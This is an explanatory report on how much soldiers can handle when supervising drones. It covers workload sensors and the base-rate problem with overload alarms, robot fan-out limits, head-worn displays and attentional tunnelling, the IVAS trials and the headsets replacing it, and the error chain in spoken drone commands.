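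Exertion changes the heartbeat itself, so better filtering cannot solve the whole problem. In a laboratory experiment, *Accelerometer‐based heart rate adjustment for ambulatory stress research* found that posture, type of activity and recent movement together explained about three quarters of the variation in heart rate. Any effect of a soldier's mental effort has to be found in the remaining quarter, along with the effects of everything else. Heat raises the heart rate because the body sends more blood to the skin to cool itself. Fear also raises it, and in combat, fear and heavy workload often occur together.

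In the most relevant recent study of military personnel, *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload*, Dias, Michael and colleagues (2026) fitted chest straps to 72 US Air Force clinicians caring for simulated casualties in a mock aircraft. Median RMSSD, a measure of heart-rate variability, dropped from 34 milliseconds at rest to 21 during the simulations, and median heart rate rose from 81 to 104 beats a minute. The sensors could therefore easily distinguish work from rest. Posture alone does not explain the difference, because heart-rate variability also fell during a take-off phase, when the clinicians were seated as they had been at rest.

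But the raw heart measures had almost no relation to the clinicians' own NASA-TLX workload ratings. Only RMSSD showed a relation, and only after Dias and colleagues adjusted for each person's resting value. That relation was weak, with a standardised coefficient of about −0.27 for overall workload. A strap may therefore be unable to show whether a medic is coping, even if it reliably detects that she is working.

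There is even less evidence on infantry. *Real-time monitoring of military health and readiness* noted in 2025 that there were "few to no examples" of predicting cognitive outcomes from wearables in a military context.

### Why most overload alarms may be false

Suppose, for illustration, that someone solves these problems well enough to build a detector with 85 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity. It then gives an alarm in 85 per cent of the moments when a soldier is overloaded, and stays silent in 85 per cent of the moments when she is not. Suppose too that she is overloaded 10 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 moments:

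1. She is overloaded in 100, and the detector gives an alarm in 85 of them.
2. She is not overloaded in 900, and the detector gives an alarm in 15 per cent of those, or 135.
3. The detector therefore gives 85 + 135 = 220 alarms.
4. The share of alarms that are right is 85 / 220, or about 39 per cent.

In general, if *b* is the share of time she is overloaded, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alarms that are right is

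*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)).

Laboratory results hide this because experimenters often make half the trials hard. The same detector would be right in 85 per cent of its alarms with *b* at 50 per cent, but in only about 15 per cent with *b* at 3 per cent. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, since a detector that never gave an alarm would be 90 per cent accurate for a soldier who was overloaded a tenth of the time.

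Waiting for two alarms in a row would probably help less than a simple calculation suggests. If errors were independent, alarms would be right 78 per cent of the time, though the detector would catch only 72 per cent of overloaded moments. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a squad leader who sets off a false alarm by running uphill is probably still running when the software checks again. Raising the specificity would help more, but it would have to rise from 85 to nearly 98 per cent to make four in five alarms right without losing sensitivity.

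Whether 39 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. There are 135 false alarms for every 85 true ones, so acting on alarms is worthwhile only if the benefit of acting on a true one is at least 1.6 times the harm of acting on a false one. Delaying a message about next week's vehicle inspection easily meets that condition, but taking a drone away from someone using it to look behind a barn may not.

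### Letting the system take over when she is overloaded

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does according to the person's state or the situation. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried this on a large scale in the early 2000s in its Augmented Cognition programme. Contractors combined brain, heart and other sensors to estimate when someone was running short of attention or memory, and then changed what the computer presented. For foot soldiers, a team led by Honeywell built a system that delayed less important messages when the estimated load was high. Delaying messages suits a detector that is often wrong, because the soldier can still read them later. But the software must also identify which messages matter, and that can change. A routine report of a closed road becomes urgent once the squad has to leave by that road.

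Letting software take over a task carries more risk. Adams and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which software used workload estimates to adjust how much of a simulated aircraft-control system was automated, and overall performance improved. But the researchers knew in advance which tasks people would be doing and when the workload would change. A squad leader's headset would have to infer from her movements and speech whether she was planning a route, calming a farmer or resting, and Adams's group was still developing that ability.

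Timing is also difficult. Dias and colleagues calculated heart-rate variability over two-minute windows, and an ambush could be over before the first window was complete. Shorter windows detect changes sooner but produce noisier estimates. If the software takes over a drone when the operator's load passes a threshold, her load may fall, so the software hands the drone back and her load rises again. Engineers can prevent this cycling by setting a lower threshold for handing the drone back, but the operator then spends longer without control of it and knows less about it when it returns to her.

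A soldier's workload may also be slow to fall after a task gets easier. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms, reported the colour of a drone that had vanished, and rated their workload. When a swarm shrank by two drones, their ratings tended to stay higher than for a swarm that had been that size all along. This effect disappeared after changes of eight or more drones. The effects were modest and the participants were online volunteers, so the result is only a hint that removing one small task may help an overloaded soldier less than the task's size would suggest.

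The simplest alternative is to let the squad leader hand over the drone with a spoken word. She then knows who is flying it, and no detector is needed. This fails if she is too busy to notice that she needs help. A reasonable compromise would let the software make only small, reversible changes by itself and leave transfers of control to her.

### How many robots one person can supervise

A designer can also avoid overload by giving her fewer machines. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out:

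fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to set it going again. Suppose a drone can search for 60 seconds before it needs a new order, and giving the order takes 15 seconds. While the first drone searches, the operator has time to give orders to 60 / 15 = 4 others, so she can handle five in all.

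That figure applies only if the drones need help one at a time, the operator switches between them instantly, and she has nothing else to do. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time to the formula. If the operator needs ten more seconds to finish what she is doing and remember where the next drone was, each interaction takes 25 seconds, and fan-out falls to 60 / 25 + 1 = 3.4. A squad leader who can give drones only half her attention can manage half of that, or 1.7, so on these figures the two drones she already has are too many.

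Hunt and colleagues stress that the limit varies with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour. A new design can raise or lower it. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in DARPA's underground robot trials, whose rules allowed only one human supervisor. The team had planned for very little supervision, but the robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or locations, so the supervisor had to step in. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew larger and more complex, but changes to the interface then reduced it.

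The largest published workload figures come from DARPA's OFFSET programme, which tested swarms of ground robots and small aircraft at US Army urban training sites. At the programme's last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, Adams and colleagues studied two people who took turns commanding a swarm of around 100 vehicles, some of them simulated. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a command room and ordered tactics such as "survey this building", and software chose the vehicles and planned their paths. Sensors and models produced a workload estimate every five seconds.

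Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were above the overload threshold. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots, but they showed this only for two people in one room, both of whom had helped to develop the system. Other staff changed batteries, monitored safety and relayed instructions. The vehicles identified most objects by reading printed tags, so the commander did not have to handle the mistakes that image recognition would make with real people and trucks. The workload estimates were also rough. The equipment could not track the commander's eyes, so Adams and colleagues took visual workload from a model of one person supervising one aircraft.

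The heavy workload in the exercise came when automation or communications failed, and that is more useful to a designer than the headline figure. The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, on a day when the communications network kept failing, while the commander was trying to get orders through to a few dozen simulated vehicles. One commander felt "red lined" when picking out vehicles by hand, which was necessary because the software could not be trusted to keep simulated and real ones apart. A tester who wants to know how many drones a squad leader can manage should therefore include a jammed link and a drone that does not respond.

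Another OFFSET team divided the work among five roles, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). They included a commander who followed events without directing the robots, an operator who turned the plan into orders, and an engineer who watched the network and the condition of individual machines. In Ukraine, crews flying small explosive drones by live video have commonly had two or more people for one aircraft, with a pilot flying while others navigate or prepare the drone. This fits the formula because a drone that needs constant steering has a neglect time near zero and a fan-out of about one. Manufacturers are nevertheless planning for each person to direct more drones. Sampson (2026) reports in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* that BAE Systems expects fighter pilots to direct swarms of drones as well as fly.

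### Who may see a soldier's body data

Being watched can change the readings. On 16 November, the OFFSET commander worked in front of a large group of official visitors and, shortly before the start, rated their own stress at the highest possible level. While the visitors watched, 16.2 per cent of the workload estimates were above the overload threshold, compared with 4.7 per cent after they left. Part of the difference came from real work, because the commander was launching as many vehicles as possible and stepping in sooner than usual to clear blockages, but stress probably also contributed by raising heart and breathing rates. The software's estimate of physical workload reached as high as 61 on a 100-point scale when the commander, who was standing in a room with two hand controllers, rated it at 18.

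A sensor that reports to a superior could have a similar effect every day. The US Air Force is studying whether headphones with electrodes can track "cognitive fitness", in a $1.2 million project with the company Neurable. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports that some scientists fear the ability to monitor service members' minds will outpace the ability to protect the data from misuse. A medic could use such data to spot heat illness, and a design team could use it to find the screen on which soldiers get stuck, but a commander could also use it to decide who gets promoted. US health-privacy rules let military clinicians pass some information to commanders, such as fitness for duty, and mostly do not cover data that an equipment maker collects outside health care. If the headset transmits the readings by radio, an enemy might also learn from them. An optimiser might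 take them as an input, which a later section covers.

Soldiers who expect the data to affect their careers have reasons to spoil it. They can loosen a strap, leave a sensor uncharged or, less noticeably, distort their resting measurements. The more useful heart measures compare a soldier with her own resting level, so if she is tense or has just climbed the stairs when the medic records that level, she will look calmer on patrol than she is. Questionnaires are even easier to distort. A programme that punished high readings could therefore make soldiers appear well rested and fail to identify which equipment was overloading them.

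When a headset is being tested, the safest arrangement is for the test team to keep individual readings to itself, give commanders only group results, and delete the individual readings on a date the soldiers know in advance. In operations, the same rule would prevent one legitimate use of the readings: a platoon commander could not use them to notice that a squad leader is overloaded and give one of her drones to someone else. Even if he could see the readings, he would still have to radio her to check if only about two in five of the detector's alarms were correct.

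## Showing information in a headset

A squad leader checking a map on a handheld device has to look down, refocus, find her place and look up again. A head-worn display saves most of that effort by putting the information in front of her eyes. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, cite an estimate that refocusing between near and far objects can take up to four seconds. The optics in a headset avoid this delay by making the symbols appear as distant as the landscape. But the squad leader still has to divide her attention between the symbols and the ground, and a symbol can cover something she needs to see.

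A designer can fix a symbol to the world or to the screen. A box that stays on a truck as the wearer turns her head is world-referenced, while a compass heading that stays at the bottom of the display is screen-referenced. A world-referenced symbol saves her from working out which object it refers to, but the headset must measure precisely which way her head is pointing. If the measurement is off by two degrees, a box meant for a truck 100 metres away appears 3.5 metres to one side, perhaps on a farmer standing nearby.

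### What a display adds to awareness

Much of what a headset can show helps with noticing, the first of Endsley's three levels of awareness. Dots can mark teammates who are out of sight, and sensors can warn of things a soldier would probably miss. Seck (2026), in *US Army eyes developing soldier-worn drone detection gear*, describes early Army work on a light sensor that would pick up the sound of a drone following a soldier.

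A small map showing the truck, the gate and the squad leader's soldiers may support the second level, understanding, better than a label on the truck, because she can see who is exposed. Shading the ground visible from the truck would support the third level, foreseeing, better than the green route line, but it would cover much of the scene.

All of these symbols go out of date. A soldier walking at five kilometres an hour covers about 80 metres in a minute, so a dot that is a minute old may be on the wrong side of the barn. If the squad leader takes it as current, she could fire towards her own soldier.

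### Clutter, a narrower view and discomfort

Every added symbol makes the others harder to find. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) treated the choice between a headset and a handheld display as a trade-off between this clutter and the disadvantage of looking down. The better choice depends on the information. In cars and aircraft, displays in the forward view help most when people have to combine a symbol, such as a marker pointing to an object on the runway, with something in the scene. They help less with information that people can read by itself, such as altitude. By that reasoning, the box around the truck belongs in the squad leader's view, but her ammunition count can stay on a handheld device.

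Headsets can also narrow what the wearer sees. A person with normal vision sees about 200 degrees from side to side, whereas some displays that Yeh and colleagues reviewed in 1998 covered as little as 52. They describe an experiment in which pairs of people tried to spot each other's simulated aircraft, one through an opaque headset with a 60-degree view and the other inside a dome with the scene projected all around. People in the dome detected their opponents faster and more accurately. A see-through display doesn't have to block the rest of the scene, though its housing may.

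Another experiment in their review suggested that people who use a headset while walking may miss obstacles. The experiment did not compare headsets with handheld displays, and people looking down at a phone miss obstacles too. Headsets also put weight on the neck, and an image that lags behind head movement can make the wearer sick.

### Marked targets and unmarked dangers

A mark on one object can draw attention away from another, an effect psychologists call attentional tunnelling. Researchers saw something similar decades ago in simulated landings, where pilots who flew by symbols in their forward view missed obstructions on the runway more often than those who used instruments lower down.

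Yeh and colleagues looked for the effect in a simulated scouting mission with eight civilians and eight Army personnel. Each participant sat in a small room with hilly terrain displayed on the walls and wore glasses that imitated a headset. In every trial, a tank, a soldier or a land mine was hidden in the terrain. For all of the tanks and half of the mines, an arrow pointed towards the target and changed to a target marker once the target was in view. The hidden soldiers were not cued. While searching, participants also watched a bar on the display and pressed a button whenever it reached a mark.

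In one trial in ten, a nuclear device appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. It never had a cue, but the experimenters made it stand out more from the background than the other targets did and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

Participants found nearly all of the expected targets with or without a cue, and they found cued mines much faster than uncued ones. They found the nuclear device, the most important target, 72 per cent of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53 per cent of the time when it was near a cued tank.

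Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated that drop. It compared cued tanks with uncued soldiers, so part of the difference may be due to the objects rather than the cues. Each trial also ended once the participant had reported one object, so participants could not look again. A squad leader who has found the truck can keep searching, although by then she may have fired or sent her soldiers forward.

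Placing the marker directly over the target did not clearly solve the problem. Participants with world-referenced symbols found more of the devices near uncued soldiers than those with screen-referenced symbols did. They also found more near cued tanks, but that difference was not statistically significant. Even a box drawn precisely around the truck could therefore keep the squad leader from seeing a man with a rocket launcher beside it.

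The reliability of the cues also affects what people notice. In Yeh and Wickens's *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were right either 100 or 75 per cent of the time. Yeh's *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000) found that people noticed unexpected targets near a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable. If this holds for soldiers on patrol, better recognition software will make tunnelling worse, because they will have less reason to look beyond the marks.

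Newer headsets still have this problem. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), 56 people searched for targets using several kinds of headset cue. As the title suggests, the cues could be persuasive even when they were wrong.

The US Army has been developing software that finds targets automatically, called aided target recognition. The Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* describes a trial in which a small drone took off, flew to an area, searched it and sent back the targets it had detected, without further human help. Soldiers saw the results on the handheld device they already carry. Sergeant Brian Ward, a squad leader, called it "a game changer" because the software circled people and followed them as they moved. His comment is good evidence that soldiers want such a tool, but he could not have known which people the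 software had failed to circle, or whether he had overlooked them.

### When marking is worth it

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, examined how reliable such highlighting has to be. The cueing experiment suggests that reliability is not enough, because even a correct mark can do harm if it hides a more serious threat. The earlier threshold for recommendations doesn't account for this, since it counted harm only when the aid was wrong.

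Let *g* be the increase in the share of ordinary targets that the squad leader finds when the headset marks them, and *u* the chance that a more important, unmarked danger is also present. Let *d* be the drop in her chance of noticing that danger, and *k* the number of times worse it is to miss the danger than to miss an ordinary target. Even if every mark is correct, marking is worthwhile only if

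*g* > *udk*.

If *u* is 10 per cent and *d* is 19 points, as in the experiment, and marks help her find 10 points more of the ordinary targets (a figure chosen for illustration), the right-hand side is 1.9 points times *k*. Marking then does more harm than good if missing the unmarked danger is more than about five times as bad as missing an ordinary target. If such dangers turn up in only one scene in fifty, the figure rises to about 26 times. In the experiment, the cues saved time but hardly changed how many expected targets people found, so a tester would also have to decide how much a few seconds matter. At the farm, they might matter a great deal if the truck's crew is about to open fire, and almost not at all if the squad is lying behind a wall waiting for the drone.

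### What happened to IVAS

The US Army has tried for decades to put a display in front of the infantryman's eyes. The initial design for one system, Land Warrior, had an opaque screen about an inch from one eye, with a field of view of about 40 degrees, according to the National Academies. The Army's most expensive attempt was the later Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a version of Microsoft's HoloLens goggles. IVAS combined a see-through display with thermal and low-light cameras, a compass, map software and a link to the sight on the soldier's rifle. The Army meant to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with it.

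The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, observed the main trial at Fort Bragg in 2022. According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its existing night-vision devices and handheld equipment. Soldiers also fired on three ranges, by day and night, with both sets of equipment.

The company was more successful in its missions with the equipment it already had than with IVAS. On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets and engaged targets more slowly with IVAS. Most reported at least one physical symptom, such as disorientation, eyestrain, headaches, nausea, neck strain or tunnel vision. Soldiers also complained about poor performance in low light, limited peripheral vision and difficulty telling friend from foe.

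Stars and Stripes (2022), citing a summary of the full 79-page document, reported that more than 80 per cent of the soldiers who felt discomfort had symptoms in under three hours. If the affected soldiers were the majority that DOT&E mentions, at least two in five of all wearers felt unwell within three hours, on missions that lasted three days. C4ISRNET's *Microsoft’s mixed reality goggles left troops with headaches* (2022) noted that Nickolas Guertin, who then ran DOT&E, did not call the device a failure. He advised the Army to fix the discomfort before issuing it more widely.

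The comparison is limited because the company did only one mission with its existing equipment, which its soldiers had presumably used for much longer than the headset, and the public summary gives no hit rates. It is also hard to separate the effect of the symbols on the display from that of dim cameras, sore necks and crashing software. The trial therefore gives strong evidence against that headset but little evidence about whether labels and routes are a good idea. It does show why testers need a group using ordinary equipment. Without one, the Army would have learned that soldiers could complete missions in IVAS, but not that they did better with their existing equipment.

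The Army then planned two improved versions, 1.1 with a better low-light sensor and 1.2 with a new shape. Janes had already reported a plan to reduce the display's field of view from 80 to 70 degrees. In 2024, the programme office held events with version 1.2, but DOT&E noted that they were not meant to be operationally realistic. A realistic assessment was due in April 2025, but that month the Army cancelled it and approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to the defence company Anduril. DOT&E later recorded that the Army would not test, produce or field any version of IVAS. The redesigned headset therefore never went through the kind of trial in which its predecessor had done badly.

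### The designs competing to replace it

The replacement programme is called Soldier Borne Mission Command. In September 2025, Rivet announced a $195 million agreement and Anduril announced a $159 million contract (Simkins, 2025, *Here’s what’s new in soldier gear in 2025 and beyond*). DefenseScoop lists Elbit Systems of America as a third supplier.

Rivet's Hard Spec is a pair of toughened smart glasses. Terrill reports that the company first intended it to give infantry information for targeting and navigation, and has since extended it to other work, including mechanical jobs.

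Anduril's EagleEye is a family of headsets. One version for the Army uses glasses made with Oakley and Meta. Another, described in Defense Daily's *Anduril Unveils EagleEye AI-Powered Headsets, Building Variant For Army’s SBMC Program*, is meant mainly for night use. It encloses the whole face in ballistic protection and shows the outside scene on a display inside. The glasses are lighter and stay transparent if the electronics fail. The enclosed version can place symbols over the whole scene, but its wearer depends on cameras and screens to see anything.

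In the prototype that Army Rangers tried in August 2026, a bar of night-vision and thermal sensors folded down over the glasses after dark. Quay Barnett, who runs Anduril's work on soldier systems, told DefenseScoop that the company did not think this was the right solution for night use. The next version will have digital night vision, with high-resolution screens closer to the eye, so that the symbols available by day can also be shown at night.

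Barnett said the Rangers' comments would go into the new design. The government had already approved the change when he spoke, two weeks after the trial, so the comments may not have prompted it. Anduril was still waiting for Army permission to quote the Rangers. The company expects to deliver 170 of the new prototypes, with tests starting in late January or early February 2027.

Barnett also said the new screens would expand the field of view by about 70 per cent compared with current night-vision systems. Ordinary night-vision goggles show a circle about 40 degrees across. The new view would be about 68 degrees across if the 70 per cent refers to width, but only about 52 degrees if it refers to area.

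Anduril claimed in October 2025 that EagleEye "reduces weight and cognitive load". Defense Daily quotes the claim without any supporting measurement. Ten months later, Barnett told DefenseScoop that the display weighs about 110 grams and that some functions that took 21 button presses now take two. These are sensible improvements, and fewer presses should mean less time in menus. But the 110 grams may not include the separate computer and battery, and a headset that is quicker to operate could still raise workload by showing more. Settling the claim would require comparing soldiers' workload on the same task with and without the headset, and neither account includes such a comparison. The next independent evidence may come from DOT&E, which has said it will cover the new programme in its annual reports.

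### Choosing what to show

A designer first has to decide what the squad leader sees when she hasn't asked for anything. The cueing results are a reason to show little, because each mark draws her attention away from whatever the software has missed. But a display that shows nothing until she asks can't warn her of a danger she doesn't know about. A reasonable rule is to interrupt her only for urgent things she is unlikely to notice herself, and to leave the rest a button press away. A cautious starting point for the farm might look like this, though a design team would have to test it with soldiers.

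| Information | Shown without asking | Shown on request |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy drone nearby | An arrow in its direction, for a few seconds | Type, distance and time of detection |
| Truck in the yard | A thin outline that fades | Description, source and age of the sighting |
| Her own soldiers | A warning if her rifle points towards one she cannot see | All positions, with the age of each |
| Route | The next covered position | The whole route and the alternatives |
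| Messages and battery level | Nothing, unless urgent | A list on the handheld device |

Anduril's controls already allow something similar. Barnett said that holding a button briefly brings up quick information, holding it longer brings up more detail, and both disappear when the soldier lets go. This suits a soldier who may need both hands at any moment, since she need not remember to close a menu. It works less well for someone who needs to study a map while gripping a rifle.

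Hiding information can also mislead. A soldier who has set the display to show only vehicles may later forget the setting and take an unmarked yard to mean that the software has found nobody there. A small sign that stays visible while a filter is on would prevent some of these mistakes. The headset should also let the soldier see which ground the drones have searched, because a hedge may be unmarked only because no camera has examined it. That information would fit better on the map than over the landscape, where it would cover the hedge.

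### Marking uncertainty and switching off

It can be uncertain what an object in a headset display is, where it is or whether it is still there, and a single confidence score would not show which of these is in doubt. If the software cannot tell a rifle from a spade, the label can read "person, long object". If the position may be off by several metres, a shaded area shows this better than a tight box. An old sighting can fade or show its age in minutes. These signs also take up space and attention, so a designer should test whether soldiers read them correctly under pressure, not only whether they can explain them afterwards. The findings on partly reliable cues give some reason to expect such signs to help, since people who knew that the marks could be wrong may have looked around more. But those people learned about the errors by working with the cues, and a sign such as a dotted outline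 may not have the same effect.

Finally, the soldier needs a way to clear the display at once, by touch, with gloves on. Anduril's controls include what Barnett called a "kill mode", which returns the soldier to her natural view. This is simple with daytime glasses, but with digital night vision the same screen shows both the symbols and the outside world, so turning it off would leave her in the dark. The symbols and the night-vision picture therefore need separate controls, and she needs another way to see in case the screen fails.

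When a soldier clears the display, the radio and warnings of an approaching drone should continue, the warnings perhaps as a sound. When she turns the symbols back on, old sightings should either show their age or stay hidden. If the headset gives orders that she has ten seconds to veto, clearing the display should stop the countdown, because she needs to see an order to veto it.

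## Commanding machines by voice

Speaking lets a squad leader give orders without taking a hand off her rifle to press a button or her eyes off the yard to choose from a menu. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, most people also talk faster than they type, especially under stress. But a tap on a map gives the drone an exact location, while with a spoken order, software has to work out her words, her meaning and the location she has in mind, and it can get any of them wrong.

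### One order from mouth to drone

The squad leader looks towards the farm and says, "Two, look behind that building and stay low." She means the barn. The order then goes through seven steps:

1. A microphone picks up her voice.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into words.
3. An interpreter, now often a large language model, turns the words into a task for a particular drone.
4. Software matches "that building" to a place.
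5. A planner works out a flight path.
6. The headset reads the order back so that she can correct it.
7. A radio sends the order, and the drone carries it out.

Noise from gunfire and engines can interfere with spoken orders at the microphone. *Field experiments using SPEAR* (Czerniak, Juneja and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that avoids much of this noise by picking up speech inside the ear canal. Officer candidates at Fort Benning used it with a hand controller to operate a bomb-disposal robot. An in-ear microphone probably picks up whispers less well, because it relies on vibrations that travel from the voice through the head, and a whisper produces little vibration. At the farm, the squad leader would whisper before the shooting started and shout once it had.

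Software trained on calm recordings may also misrecognise a voice changed by stress. Accents cause a similar problem, which an average can hide. For example, if the software correctly recognises 99 per cent of orders from each of seven soldiers and 83 per cent from an eighth, its average is 97 per cent, but it gets about one in six of the eighth soldier's orders wrong. Accuracy per word can also mislead, because at 97 per cent per word, only about 74 per cent of ten-word orders would be free of errors if errors were independent. Many of the errors would be harmless, but losing the first word of "don't cross the road" reverses the order.

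A short, fixed vocabulary should help speech recognition. Barber, Wohleber and colleagues (2014), in *Development of a Squad Level Vocabulary for Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that recognisers designed around a well-defined set of words are likely to cope better with noisy military settings. Designers can also pick words that sound different from one another. But soldiers have to remember the list under fire, and it may not include a command they need, such as "stay low".

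Even if the software recognizes every word correctly, "stay low" could mean below the roof or below the hedge. Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, propose a design for controlling several drones that would give the language model the map and the operator's current selection of drones. The design would then check the resulting task against both. Such a check can stop an impossible order, but not a sensible order that the squad leader never gave. Software can also ask her what she meant. Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Army researchers create pioneering approach to conversational artificial intelligence* describes dialogue software with techniques for deciding when missing information means it should ask for help. That suits an order with no destination, but it would not help with "that building" if the software had already interpreted it as the house.

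The squad leader is looking at the barn, but the drone's camera may be centred on the house. "The building on the left" is ambiguous unless the software can determine whose left she means. Tracking the direction of her head would help, though a small error could select the neighbouring building. The surest method is to touch the barn on a map and speak the rest of the order, but this requires a free hand.

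A planner can then turn a correct order into a bad flight, for example by sending the drone low over the truck. Drones can also get in each other's way. In a prototype that Krishnan and Ting built in 2014, drones sent to the same destination would have collided, so the software shifted each drone's destination by a small random distance.

Jamming can block the squad leader's order or the drone's acknowledgement. Either way she hears nothing, so she doesn't know whether the drone is on its way. The 2014 prototype numbered its messages so that both ends could detect a lost one, but it kept showing a crashed drone at its last reported position. Late orders are also dangerous, because a drone that receives "come back" two minutes late may lead the enemy to the squad's new position. Orders should therefore expire after a set time.

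The SPEAR trial also asked soldiers about limited and unlimited movement commands. A drone told to go "forward ten metres" stops by itself, but one told to go "forward" may continue until it receives a "stop" command, which the enemy can jam. Limited commands are therefore safer wherever the link is unreliable.

A single AI model could do most of this work, taking in the squad leader's voice and the drone's video and producing flight commands. Krishnan and Ting argue for separate steps, because when a single model sends a drone to the wrong place, the operator cannot tell whether it misinterpreted the words, lost track of the object or chose a bad position. But separate steps can lose information. If the recogniser passes on only the word "van", the next step cannot take into account that "barn" was almost as likely, whereas a single model could use the video to rule out a van. Krishnan and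 Ting give no measurements, so their paper does not show which design makes fewer errors. An army that has to approve and repair the system still has good reason to prefer separate steps, because it can find out which one failed.

### When speaking adds to workload

Giving orders by voice can demand a lot of attention, even if soldiers would need "limited to no training" because speech is natural, as Gervits, one of the Army dialogue researchers, said. The psychologist Christopher Wickens, who worked on the cueing experiments described earlier, explains why with his multiple-resource theory, which holds that people have several partly separate mental resources and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same ones. The theory distinguishes seeing from hearing, verbal from spatial thinking, and responding by hand from responding by voice. In a version that Wickens published in 2002,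 each pair of demands has a conflict value, and a value of 1 means that a person cannot meet both at once. Two spoken responses have a value of 1 because nobody can say two things at the same time.

Applied to the squad leader, the theory gives roughly these predictions:

| What she is doing | If she speaks to the drone | If she taps a handheld map |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the yard | Little conflict | She has to look down |
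| Aiming or climbing a wall | Little conflict | She needs a free hand |
| Listening to the radio | She may miss the message | Less conflict, unless she has to read |
| Deciding what to tell her soldiers | Both tasks need words | Less conflict |

Voice works well for an order like "come back", but the shape of a search area is easier to draw than to describe.

*Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input, and Task Load* (Levulis, DeLucia and Kim, 2018) compared voice with manual control in a simulated Black Hawk helicopter. Participants supervised two helicopters and three drones on the way to a landing zone. They classified photographs from the drones, watched for instrument warnings and answered radio calls, using a touchscreen, their voice or both. People using only their voice did worse on every task than people using touch or the combination. They also reported higher workload and lower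 situational awareness.

This result counts against voice control for anyone who is often on the radio, including the squad leader. But a helicopter commander sits in front of a screen with hands free to touch it, so the experiment left out much of what makes voice attractive to infantry. Spatial ability also had a correlation of 0.75 with the number of photographs people classified, accounting for more than half of the variation between them. A tester who gives different controls to different groups therefore needs to check that one group is not simply better at reading images.

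Speaking to a drone can also confuse other people. If a squad leader gives a drone an order over the squad's radio, a soldier may hear "go left" and obey it. A separate talk button for the drones would prevent this, but the leader would need a free finger to press it and could press the wrong button.

### Which orders deserve a read-back

Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions so that the controller can catch mistakes, and a headset can do the same for the squad leader. To see what this gains, take illustrative figures for three of the steps. The software recognises the words of an order correctly 97 per cent of the time, interprets them correctly 95 per cent of the time and finds the right place 95 per cent of the time. If these errors are independent, the chance that all three steps succeed is

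0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.875,

so about 12 per cent of orders are wrong. If the squad leader catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones when she hears them read back, about 2.5 per cent of all orders are still wrong. The final figure is slightly higher, at 2.8 per cent, because the software can also get an order wrong when she repeats it.

The benefit depends on what the headset reads back. If it repeats only the squad leader's words, "look behind that building", she can catch recognition errors but cannot tell that the software has chosen the house. If she caught 80 per cent of recognition errors and none of the others, about 10 per cent of orders would still be wrong. The headset should instead read back the software's interpretation of the order, such as "drone two, behind the barn, below roof height", or briefly outline the barn on the display. The squad leader also has to pay attention. If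 she is busy, says "yes" out of habit and catches only 40 per cent of errors, about 7.5 per cent of orders are still wrong.

Let *e* be the share of orders that are wrong, *q* the share of those that a read-back catches, and *t* the time it takes. If *H* is the harm from a wrong order, expressed as the number of seconds' delay that would be equally bad, a read-back is worthwhile when

*H* > *t* / (*eq*).

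With the figures above and a four-second read-back, the threshold is about 40 seconds. Flying behind the wrong building wastes perhaps a minute, so confirming that order is only just worthwhile. If noise cut word recognition to 80 per cent, about 28 per cent of orders would be wrong and the threshold would fall to 18 seconds, provided the squad leader could still hear the read-back.

For many orders, the drone can start moving while the headset reads the order back. This removes most of the delay and suits anything she can reverse. A design team might start with these rules and adjust them after trials:

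| Order | What the system does |
|---|---|
| "Stop" or "come back" | Acts at once, then confirms |
| "Look behind the barn" | Starts while reading back |
| "Follow that truck" | Outlines the truck and waits for a yes |
| A flight that could reveal the squad's position | Reads back the route and waits for a yes |
| Use of a weapon | Shows the target and requires a separate action by hand |

A machine should obey "stop" without first reading the order back, because stopping by mistake usually does little harm, while stopping four seconds late can cause a crash. Weapon commands need confirmation by some means other than voice, because speech recognition that got the order wrong could also register "no" as "go".

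### The Orchestrator contest

The largest public effort to build such a chain began on 13 January 2026, when the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group launched a contest for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. This software would let one person command a mixed group of drones and robotic vehicles. DIU (2026) announced up to $100 million in awards and a series of rounds, with only companies that completed each round advancing to the next. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* explains that the Pentagon wants the software because US commanders cannot spare one soldier for every drone, as Ukrainian units do.

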